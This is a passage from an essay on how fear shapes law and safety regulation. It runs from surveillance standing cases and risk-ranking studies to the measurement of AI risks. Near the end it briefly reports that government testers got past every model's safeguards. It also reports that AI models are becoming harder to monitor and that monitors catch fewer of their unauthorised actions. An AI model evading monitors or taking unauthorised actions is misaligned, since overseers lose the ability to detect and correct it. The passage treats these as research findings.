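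This part of the argument is hard to accept as an account of harm, whatever its merits as a reading of the statute. The commission had to study the risk of another accident, which might never happen, but not the distress that residents said they were already suffering. The expected loss from widespread distress could easily exceed that from a very unlikely accident.

The court's practical argument is stronger. Neighbours had already sued over jails and low-income housing, and worry about those could make people ill too. A doctor may be able to tell whether someone is ill, but not whether the cause is radiation, dislike of nuclear power or prejudice against poor tenants. An agency that studied all such claims would need psychiatric expertise and might neglect the rivers and air it was supposed to protect. The D.C. Circuit's distinction would exclude people who were merely annoyed, but not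 people whose prejudices had made them ill.

The justices said that policy should be argued in the political process, and that Congress could instruct agencies to consider fear if it wished. *Clapper* decided only who may sue and left open whether surveillance does harm. Neither decision would prevent a legislature from counting fear as a loss of welfare when it writes a law on AI.

### When fear counts on both sides of the Atlantic

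American courts recognise some injuries that depend on fear, and the opinions in *Clapper* discuss two examples. In one, people had stopped using a river because a company was polluting it. The court let them sue because the company admitted the discharges and the plaintiffs' caution was reasonable. In the other, farmers could challenge the approval of genetically modified alfalfa partly because they would have to test their own crops for contamination. They had shown that bees could carry pollen for at least two to ten miles and that farms growing the modified seed were within that range. In both cases, the plaintiffs had documented the danger before the court counted the burden of avoiding it as an injury.

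Breyer also cited a 1978 case that fits this pattern less well. The court let people near a planned nuclear plant sue, partly because of their "apprehension" about the uncertain effects of small releases of radiation. Five years later, however, the court did not require an agency to study the fear of radiation.

European courts also look for an injury before they consider the feeling of being watched, but they make the injury much easier to show. Everyone with a phone could show that the law required a company to store their data, and the Court of Justice treated the storage itself as the injury. The feeling of being watched then made that injury more serious. The plaintiffs in *Clapper* could not show that anyone had collected their data. If an American law openly ordered companies to store everyone's records, plaintiffs could show that it covered theirs, but an American court might still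 not regard storage alone as an injury.

### Do people behave differently when they feel watched?

Eichberger's objection was about evidence, and researchers later found some. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney used Snowden's June 2013 disclosures as a natural experiment. He used the US Department of Homeland Security's list of keywords for monitoring social media to choose 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as car bombs and the Taliban. He then compared the articles' monthly page views before and after the disclosures, over 32 months in all.

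Penney used an interrupted time series, which fits one trend to the months before an event and another to the months after it. He found both a sudden drop, which suggests an immediate effect, and a change of slope, which suggests a lasting one. Views of the Wikipedia articles he studied had been rising before June 2013, fell by roughly 20% to 30% depending on the calculation, and then continued to decline. Other groups of Wikipedia articles showed no comparable fall, so a general loss of readers probably does not explain the drop.

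These comparisons can't rule out a loss of interest in terrorism itself. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, for example, may have raised traffic just before the disclosures and made the later decline look steeper. Page views also don't show who stayed away, why they did, or whether they read the same material elsewhere. Still, the study measured what people did, which is much better evidence of a chilling effect than asking them whether they feel watched. It also shows that *Laird*'s contrast between subjective chill and objective harm is too simple, because a subjective fear can lead to a measurable loss of readers.

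Much of the evidence on facial recognition consists of what people say they would do. The London Policing Ethics Panel (2019), which advises the mayor's office, surveyed 1,092 Londoners about police cameras that compare passing faces with a list of wanted people. About half thought the technology would make them feel safer, but more than a third of those aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from events where the police used it. Some of them would no doubt have gone anyway, and the survey did not measure actual attendance. A better test would compare attendance at similar events with and without the cameras, though the police are most likely to use them at events that already differ from the rest.

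### From the courts to the AI Act

The courts' language has since appeared in AI law. The EU's AI Act restricts "real-time remote biometric identification", which mostly means live facial recognition, in which a computer compares the faces of people in a public place with a database as they pass. The European Commission's *Recital 32* page, which gives one of the Act's introductory paragraphs explaining its purpose but imposing no duties, warns that police use of the technology may affect the private lives of much of the population, "evoke a feeling of constant surveillance" and indirectly discourage people from gathering. It also warns that inaccurate systems can produce biased results, and that live use leaves little time to check or correct them.

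The Act's wording closely follows *Digital Rights Ireland*, but the feeling of being watched has a different source. The judges in that case attributed it to secrecy, for which openness is a natural remedy. Live facial recognition can make people feel watched even when the police put up signs, and the signs may strengthen the feeling. The Act therefore restricts the technology's use rather than relying on telling people about it.

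Article 5 bans the police from using live facial recognition in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions. They may use it where strictly necessary to:

- search for missing people or for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation
- prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- find a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

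Even then, a member state must first pass a law allowing such use. The police must assess its effect on fundamental rights and get approval from a judge or an independent authority, though in an emergency they can start without approval and request it within 24 hours. They may use the system only to look for particular people, and no one may make a decision that harms a person's legal position based only on the system's output. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025.

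The recital gives several reasons for the ban, and the details of Article 5 show which matter most. Measured error can't be the main reason, because the ban has no accuracy threshold. Suppose the police scan 50,000 people, including ten on their list, and the system recognises nine of the ten. If it wrongly flags one innocent person in 1,000, it will produce about 50 false alarms, and only 15% of its alerts will be correct. If engineers reduce that rate to one in 100,000, there will be about one false alarm for every two such operations, and 95% of alerts will be correct. That would remove most of the harm from error, but the police would still be scanning 50,000 faces, and the ban would still apply.

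The feeling of being watched does not explain the details of the ban much better. Article 5 does not ban the police from running the same software later on recorded footage, a use the Act regulates less strictly. Someone walking past a camera can't tell whether a computer is checking her face now or will do so next week, so she has much the same reason to feel watched. The ban also covers only law enforcement, although a shop's cameras could make her just as uneasy. Even when the exceptions allow live use, the system has to scan everyone to find one person. Live use by the police differs in that officers can act on a match at once, for example by stopping someone on her way to a demonstration.

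The ban therefore seems to rest mainly on what the police could do to people and what people might give up as a result. Fear matters chiefly because people who expect the police to identify them may stay away from the demonstration. That is a claim about what people do, which researchers can test. If attendance did not fall, the case for the ban would be somewhat weaker, but the police would still have the power to identify everyone who came.

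## What safety regulation driven by dread has cost and prevented

Unlike courts, which can dismiss a plaintiff whose fear they cannot tie to an injury, legislators may lose the next election if they ignore frightened voters. Fear has therefore shaped a good deal of safety law, and researchers have tried to estimate what those laws cost. Most of their estimates weigh against setting priorities by dread. The best evidence on the other side comes from disasters in which officials told worried people that they were safe.

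### Thirty-one problems, ranked twice

In 1986 a task force of about 75 senior managers and experts at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began comparing 31 environmental problems. They considered cancer, other illnesses, harm to ecosystems and "welfare" effects such as damage to materials. The agency's journal published highlights of the comparison alongside opinion polls from 1984–86 and a commentary by Frederick Allen, a task force member (EPA, 1987).

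| Problem | Public concern (rank out of 15) | Experts' ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical waste disposal | High (1) | Medium to low |
| Chemical plant accidents | High (3) | Mixed, or medium to low |
| Outdoor air pollution | High (4) | High to medium |
| Pesticides in food | Medium (7) | High to medium |
| Indoor air pollution | Low (10) | High for health |
| Global warming | Low (15) | High for ecosystems and welfare |

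The agency's spending matched the public concerns shown in polls. According to Science, in 1987 it was spending several billion dollars on waste cleanup and several million on indoor air pollution and climate change. LSU Law writes that the study later became a "cudgel" in the fight to require cost-benefit analysis of all environmental protections.

The staff's ranking is a rather weak basis for criticism, because they had few data and often relied on professional judgement. They were willing to say that the second problem on their list was worse than the 13th, but not that it was worse than the third. When the agency's next head asked outside scientists to check the work, they broadly agreed about which problems were serious, but the health specialists refused to rank them.

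EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990) explains that the rankings also covered only the danger that remained after existing controls. Hazardous waste may have ranked low partly because the agency was spending billions on it, so a low rank is a poor reason to stop spending. The task force did not estimate how much danger additional spending would remove.

Allen adds that the experts looked at harm to the whole country, while most people think about harm to individuals. Suppose 1,000 people live beside a dump that gives each of them a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, and 100 million people breathe radon that gives each a 1 in 10,000 chance. Radon would kill 10,000 people and the dump would kill one, so the country should worry about radon. But someone living beside the dump faces ten times the danger of someone breathing radon, so she is right to complain.

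Most people who worried about dumps did not live beside one, though. In the polls, 76% called chemical waste disposal a "most serious" problem, but only 16% thought toxic waste was near enough to threaten their own health. The rest were presumably worried about other people or objected to dumping itself. Sandman, whose experiments tested how outrage affects perceived risk, thought Americans had come to see pollution as both dangerous and morally wrong. That might also explain why they worried so little about radon, which occurs naturally and is nobody's fault. *Comparing perceptions of risk* reports that in March 1990, 66% called hazardous waste sites "very serious" and 17% said the same of radon.

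### The price of a year of life

*Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected published estimates for 587 measures and converted each into dollars per year of life saved. The results ranged from measures that saved more money than they cost to measures that cost more than $10 billion for each year of life saved.

| Type of measure | Median cost per year of life | Years of life that $10 million buys at that price |
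|---|---|---|
| Medical care | $19,000 | 526 |
| Injury prevention | $48,000 | 208 |
| Control of toxins | $2,800,000 | 4 |

People dread toxins much more than falls or car crashes, so this is roughly the pattern one would expect if dread drove the spending. Tengs and John Graham later estimated that shifting money among 185 of these measures could save about 60,000 more lives a year at no extra cost.

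The law professor Lisa Heinzerling and the economist Frank Ackerman objected that agencies had never adopted many of the most expensive measures. Cancelling those measures would free no money. This seriously weakens the 60,000 figure, which depends on there being money to shift. It matters less for the medians, which still show that regulators who want to control toxins often face expensive choices.

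The method also makes slow hazards look costlier to prevent. Tengs and colleagues discounted future years of life at 5% a year, so a year saved 30 years from now counts as 0.23 of a year today. Cancers can take that long to appear, so discounting could make a toxin rule look about four times as expensive as an injury rule that saves as many years of life. But the two medians differ by a factor of 58. Counting the illnesses and damage to wildlife that toxin rules also prevent would narrow the gap further, though probably not close it.

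### Love Canal and the availability cascade

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), Kuran and Sunstein try to explain how a local worry becomes a national priority. An availability cascade is a chain reaction in which each person who voices a belief makes it seem more plausible to others. People learn from what their neighbours appear to believe, and doubters keep quiet to avoid disapproval.

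A cascade can start from very little evidence. In an invented example, each family in a town independently investigates whether a dump is dangerous, with a two in three chance of being right. The first two families announce that it is. The third has found nothing wrong but reasonably sides with them because it is outnumbered two to one. Every later family does the same, so a hundred families end up agreeing based on what two of them found. If the dump is actually safe, there is a 1 in 9 chance that the first two families will both get it wrong and mislead everyone else.

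Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, is one of Kuran and Sunstein's main cases. A chemical company had buried about 21,000 tons of waste there and in 1953 sold the land to the school board for a dollar. By the late 1970s chemicals were seeping into basements. Alarm then spread in stages:

1. Local reporters and residents drew attention to illnesses nearby. Lois Gibbs, whose son was ill, organised her neighbours.
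2. In August 1978 the state health commissioner declared an emergency and advised pregnant women and children under two to leave. Everyone else learned that they lived somewhere unfit for babies.
3. The government moved the nearest 239 families, and those who remained asked why they should stay.
4. In May 1980 the EPA released a study that reported chromosome damage in some residents but had no proper comparison group. Angry residents briefly held two of its officials hostage. Within days President Carter agreed to help hundreds more families leave.
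5. In December 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law to clean up hazardous waste sites across the country.

Kuran and Sunstein call people like Gibbs "availability entrepreneurs" because they work to make a danger vivid. In *The Laws of Fear*, Sunstein (2001) complains that Slovic's psychology neglects this social side of fear. People talk about risks that seem vivid, which makes those risks seem even more vivid.

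Love Canal is a less clear example of a false alarm than Kuran and Sunstein suggest. Later state studies found that former residents had no more cancer overall than expected, but that babies born beside the canal before the evacuation were more often premature. Residents could also smell the chemicals, so they were not just repeating what their neighbours said. If the dump had been killing people, Gibbs, the reporters and the politicians would probably have acted in much the same way, so a cascade can explain how the alarm spread without showing that it was false.

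### Deaths from avoiding danger

Dread can also kill people by leading them to choose something more dangerous. After the attacks of September 2001, many Americans avoided flying. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2006) compared fatal road crashes in the following twelve months with the average for the same months in earlier years. He estimated that about 1,500 people died on the road because they drove instead of flying, about six times the 246 passengers and crew killed on the four planes.

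A comparison with earlier years can't show why the extra people died. Su and colleagues (2009), in *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)*, found that road deaths rose mainly in the Northeast, close to the attacks, and that more of the fatal crashes there involved alcohol or drugs. If stress was the cause, as they argue, fear still caused deaths, but telling people that planes were safe would have prevented fewer of them than Gigerenzer's figure implies.

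The German government acted on a similar fear when it shut eight nuclear reactors soon after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2019), Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha used hourly data and a machine-learning model to estimate how power plants would have run without the closures. They concluded that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, and that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

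The closures would have saved lives on balance only if the chance of an accident that killed 100,000 people had been at least 1.1% a year. The Reactor Safety Study put the odds of its worst credible accident thousands of times lower. The figure of 1,100 deaths a year is uncertain, because nobody can observe what would have happened if Germany had kept its reactors and because it depends on how deadly each extra unit of pollution is assumed to be. The economists originally put the total cost at $12 billion a year, but the version they published in 2022 gives a range of €3 billion to €8 billion. Germany had been planning to give up nuclear power since 2000, so fear of another Fukushima brought the closures forward more than it caused them.

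### Did airport screening reassure anyone?

Gigerenzer's estimate implies that security theatre would have prevented about 150 deaths in a year if it had returned to flying a tenth of the travellers who had switched to driving.

*The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures on the Demand for Air Travel* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2007) compared passenger numbers at American airports that had introduced the new measures with numbers at airports that had not yet done so. Replacing private screeners with federal ones had little effect. Screening all checked baggage reduced passenger numbers by about 6%, apparently because travellers disliked the inconvenience. The paper gives a rough estimate that the resulting extra driving killed more than 100 people.

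This is evidence against the idea that visible security restores useful confidence. It isn't conclusive, because the announcement of a national programme may have calmed travellers everywhere before the new screeners reached their own airport, and a comparison between airports would miss that effect.

It is harder to tell whether screening stops attackers. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers had smuggled mock weapons or explosives past American screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Screening could still deter an attacker who doesn't know how often it fails. Stewart and Mueller (2008) estimated in *A Risk and Cost-Benefit Assessment of United States Aviation Security Measures* that reinforced cockpit doors cost about $800,000 per life saved and armed air marshals about $180 million. These figures depend on guesses about how many attacks would otherwise have succeeded, but the guesses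 would have to be very wrong for air marshals to be the better value. Few passengers feel safer because of the doors, which they barely notice.

### When the worriers were right

The BSE affair is the standard example of the danger of official reassurance. In 1989 a working party of scientists chaired by the zoologist Richard Southwood told the British government that the cattle disease was most unlikely to affect human health, but that the consequences would be extremely serious if they were wrong. Ministers repeated the reassurance much more often than the warning. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras, while the microbiologist Richard Lacey was calling for the slaughter of infected herds.

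Variant CJD, the disease people caught from infected beef, later killed 178 people in Britain. The reassurance also weakened a useful hazard rule. In 1989 the government banned the riskiest cattle offal from human food, but the BSE Inquiry found that officials had not told the people enforcing such precautions that human lives might depend on them. Abattoir workers who believe a rule is only for show are unlikely to remove all the spinal cord.

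The most alarming predictions about BSE were also wrong. In 2000 epidemiologists writing in *Nature* still could not rule out 136,000 deaths. The public was right to worry, and the government was wrong to sound so sure, but that doesn't mean the public knew how large the danger was.

Asbestos killed far more people. Gee and Greenberg (2001), in the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, date the first British warning to 1898, when the factory inspector Lucy Deane reported the harmful effects of asbestos dust. In 1931 the government introduced dust controls in parts of the industry. In 1968 occupational hygienists recommended a limit of two fibres per cubic centimetre of air. They estimated that fewer than 1% of workers exposed at that level for 50 years would show early signs of asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, but they left cancer out of the estimate. Britain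 did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999, and in the 2010s about 2,500 people a year died there of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes.

Public dread played little part in the early warnings about asbestos, which came from an inspector and later from doctors who had seen the victims. The case therefore supports listening to people close to a hazard more than following opinion polls. By 1993 many American parents dreaded asbestos, and New York City delayed the start of the school year to inspect its classrooms. Undisturbed asbestos in a classroom wall is much less dangerous than asbestos dust in a factory, and careless removal can put more fibres in the air.

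Hansen and Tickner (2013), in the second volume of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, examined 88 alleged false alarms to find out how often warnings are wrong, and accepted only four as genuine false alarms. Many of the other 84 could not be called needless regulation because the science remained unsettled or regulators had never acted. The study therefore shows that critics are too quick to say "false alarm", but not that 95% of alarms are true.

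### Who should decide?

Stephen Breyer thought that the public's fears and Congress's reactions to them fed each other. In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), he describes a New Hampshire waste site that was already clean enough for children to eat small amounts of its dirt on 70 days a year without significant harm. No children were eating dirt there, since the site was a swamp, but one company went to court over spending another $9.3 million to raise the number to 245 days.

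Breyer proposed a small, prestigious group of civil servants with experience in several agencies and in Congress, who would compare hazards across the government and move money to where it saved the most lives. They would need some protection from politicians. At Breyer's Supreme Court confirmation hearing in 1994, Senator Joseph Biden said it was "incredibly presumptuous and elitist" to assume that Americans would change their values if they saw a cost-benefit analysis.

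Breyer's plan also has practical problems. EPA officials told Science that only about 5% of their budget was truly flexible because Congress had committed the rest, so Breyer's group could have moved little money without new laws. It also might not have known where to move the money, since the health specialists refused to rank environmental problems. And the British officials who handled BSE were too insulated from the public. Breyer's plan looks best for hazards such as the New Hampshire swamp, where the experts agree and the calculations are easy.

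Sunstein agrees with much of Breyer's diagnosis. He writes that "what matters, most of the time, is actual risk, not perceived risk", because people make predictable mistakes about probability. But he also regards fear as a real harm, and he would let a government spend money to reduce even an unfounded fear if the benefits were large enough. For very unlikely dangers, though, he suggests that officials may do best to change the subject, since even reassurance can keep people thinking about them. That may be good advice about shark attacks, but it would have been disastrous for BSE, and officials can't always tell in advance which kind of danger they are dealing with.

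Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) reply in *Fear of Democracy* that many of the fears Sunstein calls irrational express people's values, so experts who override them detach the law from popular ideas of a good society. Kahan gives the example of nuclear waste. Some people object to leaving poison for later generations because of how it would reflect on their own. An expert's estimate of the chance that future engineers will solve the problem doesn't answer that objection, and a toxicologist has no special authority on what people owe their descendants.

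Sunstein answered that governments should respect people's values but not their factual errors, and that cultural cognition is largely another source of such errors. Someone who thinks a harmless chemical causes cancer is wrong, even if her belief comes from distrust of corporations. Kahan and Slovic conceded that they had overstated their case if they seemed to demand respect for every culturally grounded belief, however mistaken.

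The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016) describes ten years of research on the factual part of the dispute, including the climate survey in which the most scientifically literate people disagreed most. In one experiment, people read that 223 users of a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 non-users got better and 21 got worse. The cream did more harm than good, because 75% of users improved compared with 84% of non-users. Most people got this wrong, and those who were good with numbers did best. When similar figures described the effect of gun control on crime, being good with numbers helped much more if the correct answer suited a person's politics.

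Kahan was therefore right that these disagreements don't come simply from a failure to think hard. But the result gives little support to his claim that officials should defer to such beliefs. A person who uses her intelligence to avoid an unwelcome fact is still mistaken about it, and she will be harder to correct. Many fears also don't divide people along cultural lines. Americans' views on food colourings and mobile phone radiation, for example, don't split by worldview, and people who know more science tend to agree with the experts.

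Kahan's argument is strongest where people would keep their view after accepting the facts, as many opponents of nuclear waste might. Even then, the value behind their view may not justify a law. If someone dislikes a company and wants to ban a chemical it makes, even though she agrees the chemical is harmless, a legislature has little reason to ban it. Kahan and colleagues concede that the best defence of expert cost-benefit analysis may be that it keeps such cultural battles out of the law.

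Sunstein's rule about facts and values also offers little guidance in disputes where nobody has made a clear error. Suppose scientists can say only that a pesticide kills between five and 50 people a year, and a ban would be worth its cost if the true number were above 20. Neither supporters nor opponents of the ban are contradicting the science. More research might narrow the range, but until it does, somebody has to choose how cautious to be. Scientists know the most about pesticides, but that doesn't give them a better claim to make that choice than the people who eat the food.

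## How well the risks of AI can be measured

For most AI risks, nobody can give a range even as narrow as the five to 50 deaths a year in the pesticide example. Driverless cars are an exception, because they crash often enough to give a reliable crash rate. Expert estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, which has never happened, run from almost zero to 99%. For most other AI risks, there is some data but not enough to estimate a reliable rate.

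### Driverless cars

Waymo, which runs taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the whole distance, that is about 182 crashes instead of 1,023.

Waymo's own crashes are fairly easy to count, because a federal order requires the company to report them. The human figure takes more work:

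1. Analysts take the injury crashes that police recorded in the counties where Waymo operates, and the miles people drove there. They keep only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways.
2. They count crashed vehicles, not crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver crashed after 100. A driverless car that crashes after 100 miles has done equally badly, yet it would look twice as dangerous next to a figure of one crash per 200 miles.
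3. They add crashes that the police never heard about. The federal road safety agency estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported.
4. They give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, since crashes are more common in dense parts of a city.

The adjustment for unreported crashes is the easiest step to question, because the share of crashes that go unreported may vary by city. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's advantage would shrink to 74%, which is still large.

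Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but it publishes the data, and an outside study broadly agrees. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from a research institute that American insurers fund, reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would typically report to the police. Carrier Management (2026), an insurance magazine, adds that the study covered about 50 million driverless miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes. The results for individual cities agree less well:

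| City | Injury crashes compared with human drivers (Waymo's analysis) | Police-reportable crashes compared with human drivers (insurers' study) |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | 4% more |

Waymo's own analysis ranks San Francisco as its best city, while the insurers' study ranks it second worst. The two analyses cover different crashes and periods, and the insurers' sample for Austin was small. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistency about which crashes are reportable may explain the San Francisco figure. Even for a risk with this much data, the measured level can depend heavily on what one counts.

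The 82% figure also excludes freeways, where Waymo had driven too few miles for a comparison. Deaths are too rare to compare separately. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, they would have had about 2.7 over Waymo's distance. An equally dangerous fleet would have a 7% chance of having none, so even a record with no fatal crashes would narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

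The human drivers in the comparison include drunk and distracted ones. That is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to allow the cars, but a sober, attentive driver may gain much less by switching to a Waymo. The analysis also counts only crashes in which something touched the Waymo, so it omits a driver who swerved to avoid a Waymo and hit a wall, or a Waymo that drove through a construction site without hitting anything.

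### California's freeway ban

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three of the cars had entered a closed construction area on Route 101 on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and a video of the incident spread widely. Waymo said that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and that the cars hit nothing.

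A sceptic could see this as a panic over a video about cars that are much safer than human drivers. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road safety officials, had warned against such a reaction in July. According to Smart Cities Dive, he said regulators should judge these cars by data from millions of miles of driving, not by "overreactions caused by a single viral video".

But the data from millions of miles came from city streets, so they couldn't show whether the cars were safe on freeways. The department also had more evidence than a video. Its spokesman told KQED, in *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, that the cars kept driving into areas where people were working, even after Waymo had made corrections following similar incidents in May. Potter notes that a recall report in June described more than a dozen such incidents. A fault that remains after an attempt to fix it will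 probably cause more of them. Nine days after the ban took effect, Waymo announced two recalls. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) says they covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles.

The lack of injuries on Route 101 is weak evidence of safety. If each incursion had a 10% chance of injuring someone, 15 incursions would still have a 21% chance of injuring nobody. The average risk also understates the danger to road workers, as it does for the person living beside the dump.

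The ban could still do more harm than good. Suppose it moved ten million miles of freeway travel from Waymos to human drivers, and that the injury crash rate on freeways was one per million miles for humans and 0.5 for Waymos. The ban would then cause about five extra injury crashes, and it would have to prevent more harm than that in construction zones to reduce harm overall. Nobody can do this calculation with real figures until someone measures Waymo's crash rate on freeways.

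On balance, the ban looks like a hazard rule, because the department will lift it when Waymo shows that its cars reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles, whether or not the public has calmed down. The spokesman did say the incident in the video contributed to the decision, and publicity may have made the department act faster.

### Incident databases

For most uses of AI, nobody records anything comparable to miles driven. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that opened in 2020, consists largely of cases that journalists have covered, and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor also relies on news reports. Such collections can show that a type of harm is possible, and often how it happened, but they are a poor guide to how common it is.

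One problem with counting reports of AI harm is that the count doesn't account for how much people use AI. If reports of harm from chatbots double in a year while use triples, each use has become a third less likely to produce a report, although the count seems to show a growing danger. The count also depends on what journalists choose to cover, so it can rise because editors have become more interested in AI, much as a police campaign against an offence raises the number recorded.

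Differences in reporting rules can mislead even when reporting is compulsory. Driverless car companies must report every injury crash involving their cars, while the police hear of only 68% of injury crashes involving human drivers. If driverless cars and human drivers had the same true rate of injury crashes, the raw records would make driverless cars look 47% more dangerous. In the insurers' study, *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) name such differences as the main difficulty in comparing the two.

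Some harms never reach a database because the victim doesn't know about them. If a faulty model rejected someone's loan application and she thought a bank clerk had turned her down, even a survey like Catalonia's, which picked up unreported crimes, would miss the harm. Databases therefore probably undercount such harms much more than they undercount driverless car crashes.

### Trials of whether AI helps people do harm

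Researchers can sometimes study a danger before it hurts anyone. In an uplift trial, they randomly assign participants to use either an AI model and the internet or the internet alone, then compare how well the two groups do at a task that resembles part of a dangerous one. The difference is the "uplift" from AI.

OpenAI published an early trial of this kind in January 2024, in which 50 biology experts and 50 students answered questions about the steps in creating a biological threat. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with access to GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with access scored 0.25 points higher than students without it, but neither difference was statistically significant.

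Answering questions is much easier than working in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks that together resembled the process of building a virus. Four of those with AI models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of those with just the internet (6.6%). The trial was too small to be reassuring. Even if AI had doubled the success rate, there would probably have been about ten successes against five, which would not have been a statistically significant difference.

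Trials can also miss the rare people to whom AI would make a dangerous difference. If only one novice in 1,000 were such a person, a trial that gave AI to 77 people would have about a 7% chance of including one. An attacker may also have years to practise, whereas volunteers have weeks. Both trials tested models much weaker than those of late 2026, so their results are a poor guide to how much a current model would help.

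### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Testing the model alone is faster and cheaper. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, tests the most advanced systems this way, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 of them. A summary by the trade association techUK, *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, says that models' knowledge of chemistry and biology has gone well beyond PhD level.

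Such a test measures one part of a longer calculation. For the deliberate misuse of a model, a simple version is:

successful attacks per year = attempts per year × share that get past the model's safeguards × share that then succeed with its help

Suppose half of all attempted attacks get past the safeguards, and a new model raises the share of those that succeed from 1% to 5%. The risk grows fivefold, but its size depends on the number of attempts. With 100 attempts a year, successful attacks rise from one every two years to five every two years. With one attempt a century, they rise from one every 20,000 years to one every 4,000. A regulator can't learn the number of attempts from a capability test. The test doesn't fully measure the success rate either, because a model that answers test questions correctly may still not help an unskilled person carry out an attack.

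AISI also tests safeguards. The time its testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to a British government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The testers could still get past every system's safeguards in some way. The added time probably stops many casual users but does much less to stop someone prepared to spend a week.

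Testers can learn more about the probability of harm from a capability test that a model fails than from one it passes, because a model that can't do something dangerous has close to zero chance of doing it. But testers can't be certain that a failed test shows the limit of the model's abilities. techUK notes that "scaffolding", the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps, remains a key factor in what AI systems can do. A model that fails a test might therefore pass it months later with better scaffolding, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

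### When monitoring gets harder

Developers can also monitor AI systems in use, commonly by having one AI model review another's actions and the reasoning text it writes as it plans them. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) calls a system "monitorable" to the degree that people can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. This matters because AI systems do not always behave as their developers intend. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) cites recent incidents of this, including one during the institute's own testing.

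*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening in the newest models, some faster than AISI had expected. Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning text as they become more intelligent (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026).

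If they are right, the figures from monitoring could improve while the danger grows. Suppose one model takes 100 unauthorised actions and its monitor catches 90% of them. Its successor takes 150 and the monitor catches half. The developer records a fall from 90 incidents to 75, although the true number has risen by 50%. A developer can plant some misbehaviour to see how much the monitor catches, though a capable model's real misbehaviour may be harder to spot than the planted kind. Researchers may therefore have to keep improving their methods just to estimate the risks of advanced AI models as well as they did before, whereas estimates for driverless cars become more precise with each additional mile.

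### Expert estimates of catastrophe

Researchers have no past cases of human extinction or permanent loss of control over AI to count, so they ask experts how likely these outcomes are. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports widely different estimates. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the technology behind today's models, thinks it is effectively zero. The paper also cites a survey of thousands of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, in which roughly 40% gave catastrophic outcomes more than a 10% chance.

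Answers to a 2023 AI Impacts survey depended on the wording of the question. Some respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, and their median answer was 5%. Others estimated how likely the same outcome was to result from an inability to control AI, and their median answer was 10%. A narrower event cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so many respondents were probably giving rough impressions rather than calculated estimates.

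More careful forecasting has not produced agreement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range questions, debate the risks of AI for months. Afterwards, the median expert still put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. On a shorter-range question, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The result suggests that both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, though a forecaster who was wrong about mathematics could still be right about extinction.

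Field surveyed 111 experts, mostly academics, to find out why they disagree so much about AI risk. They fell into two loose camps, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent people might not be able to control. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43% thought such risks were generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both, which is consistent if they think the risk is real but smaller than the most severe warnings suggest.

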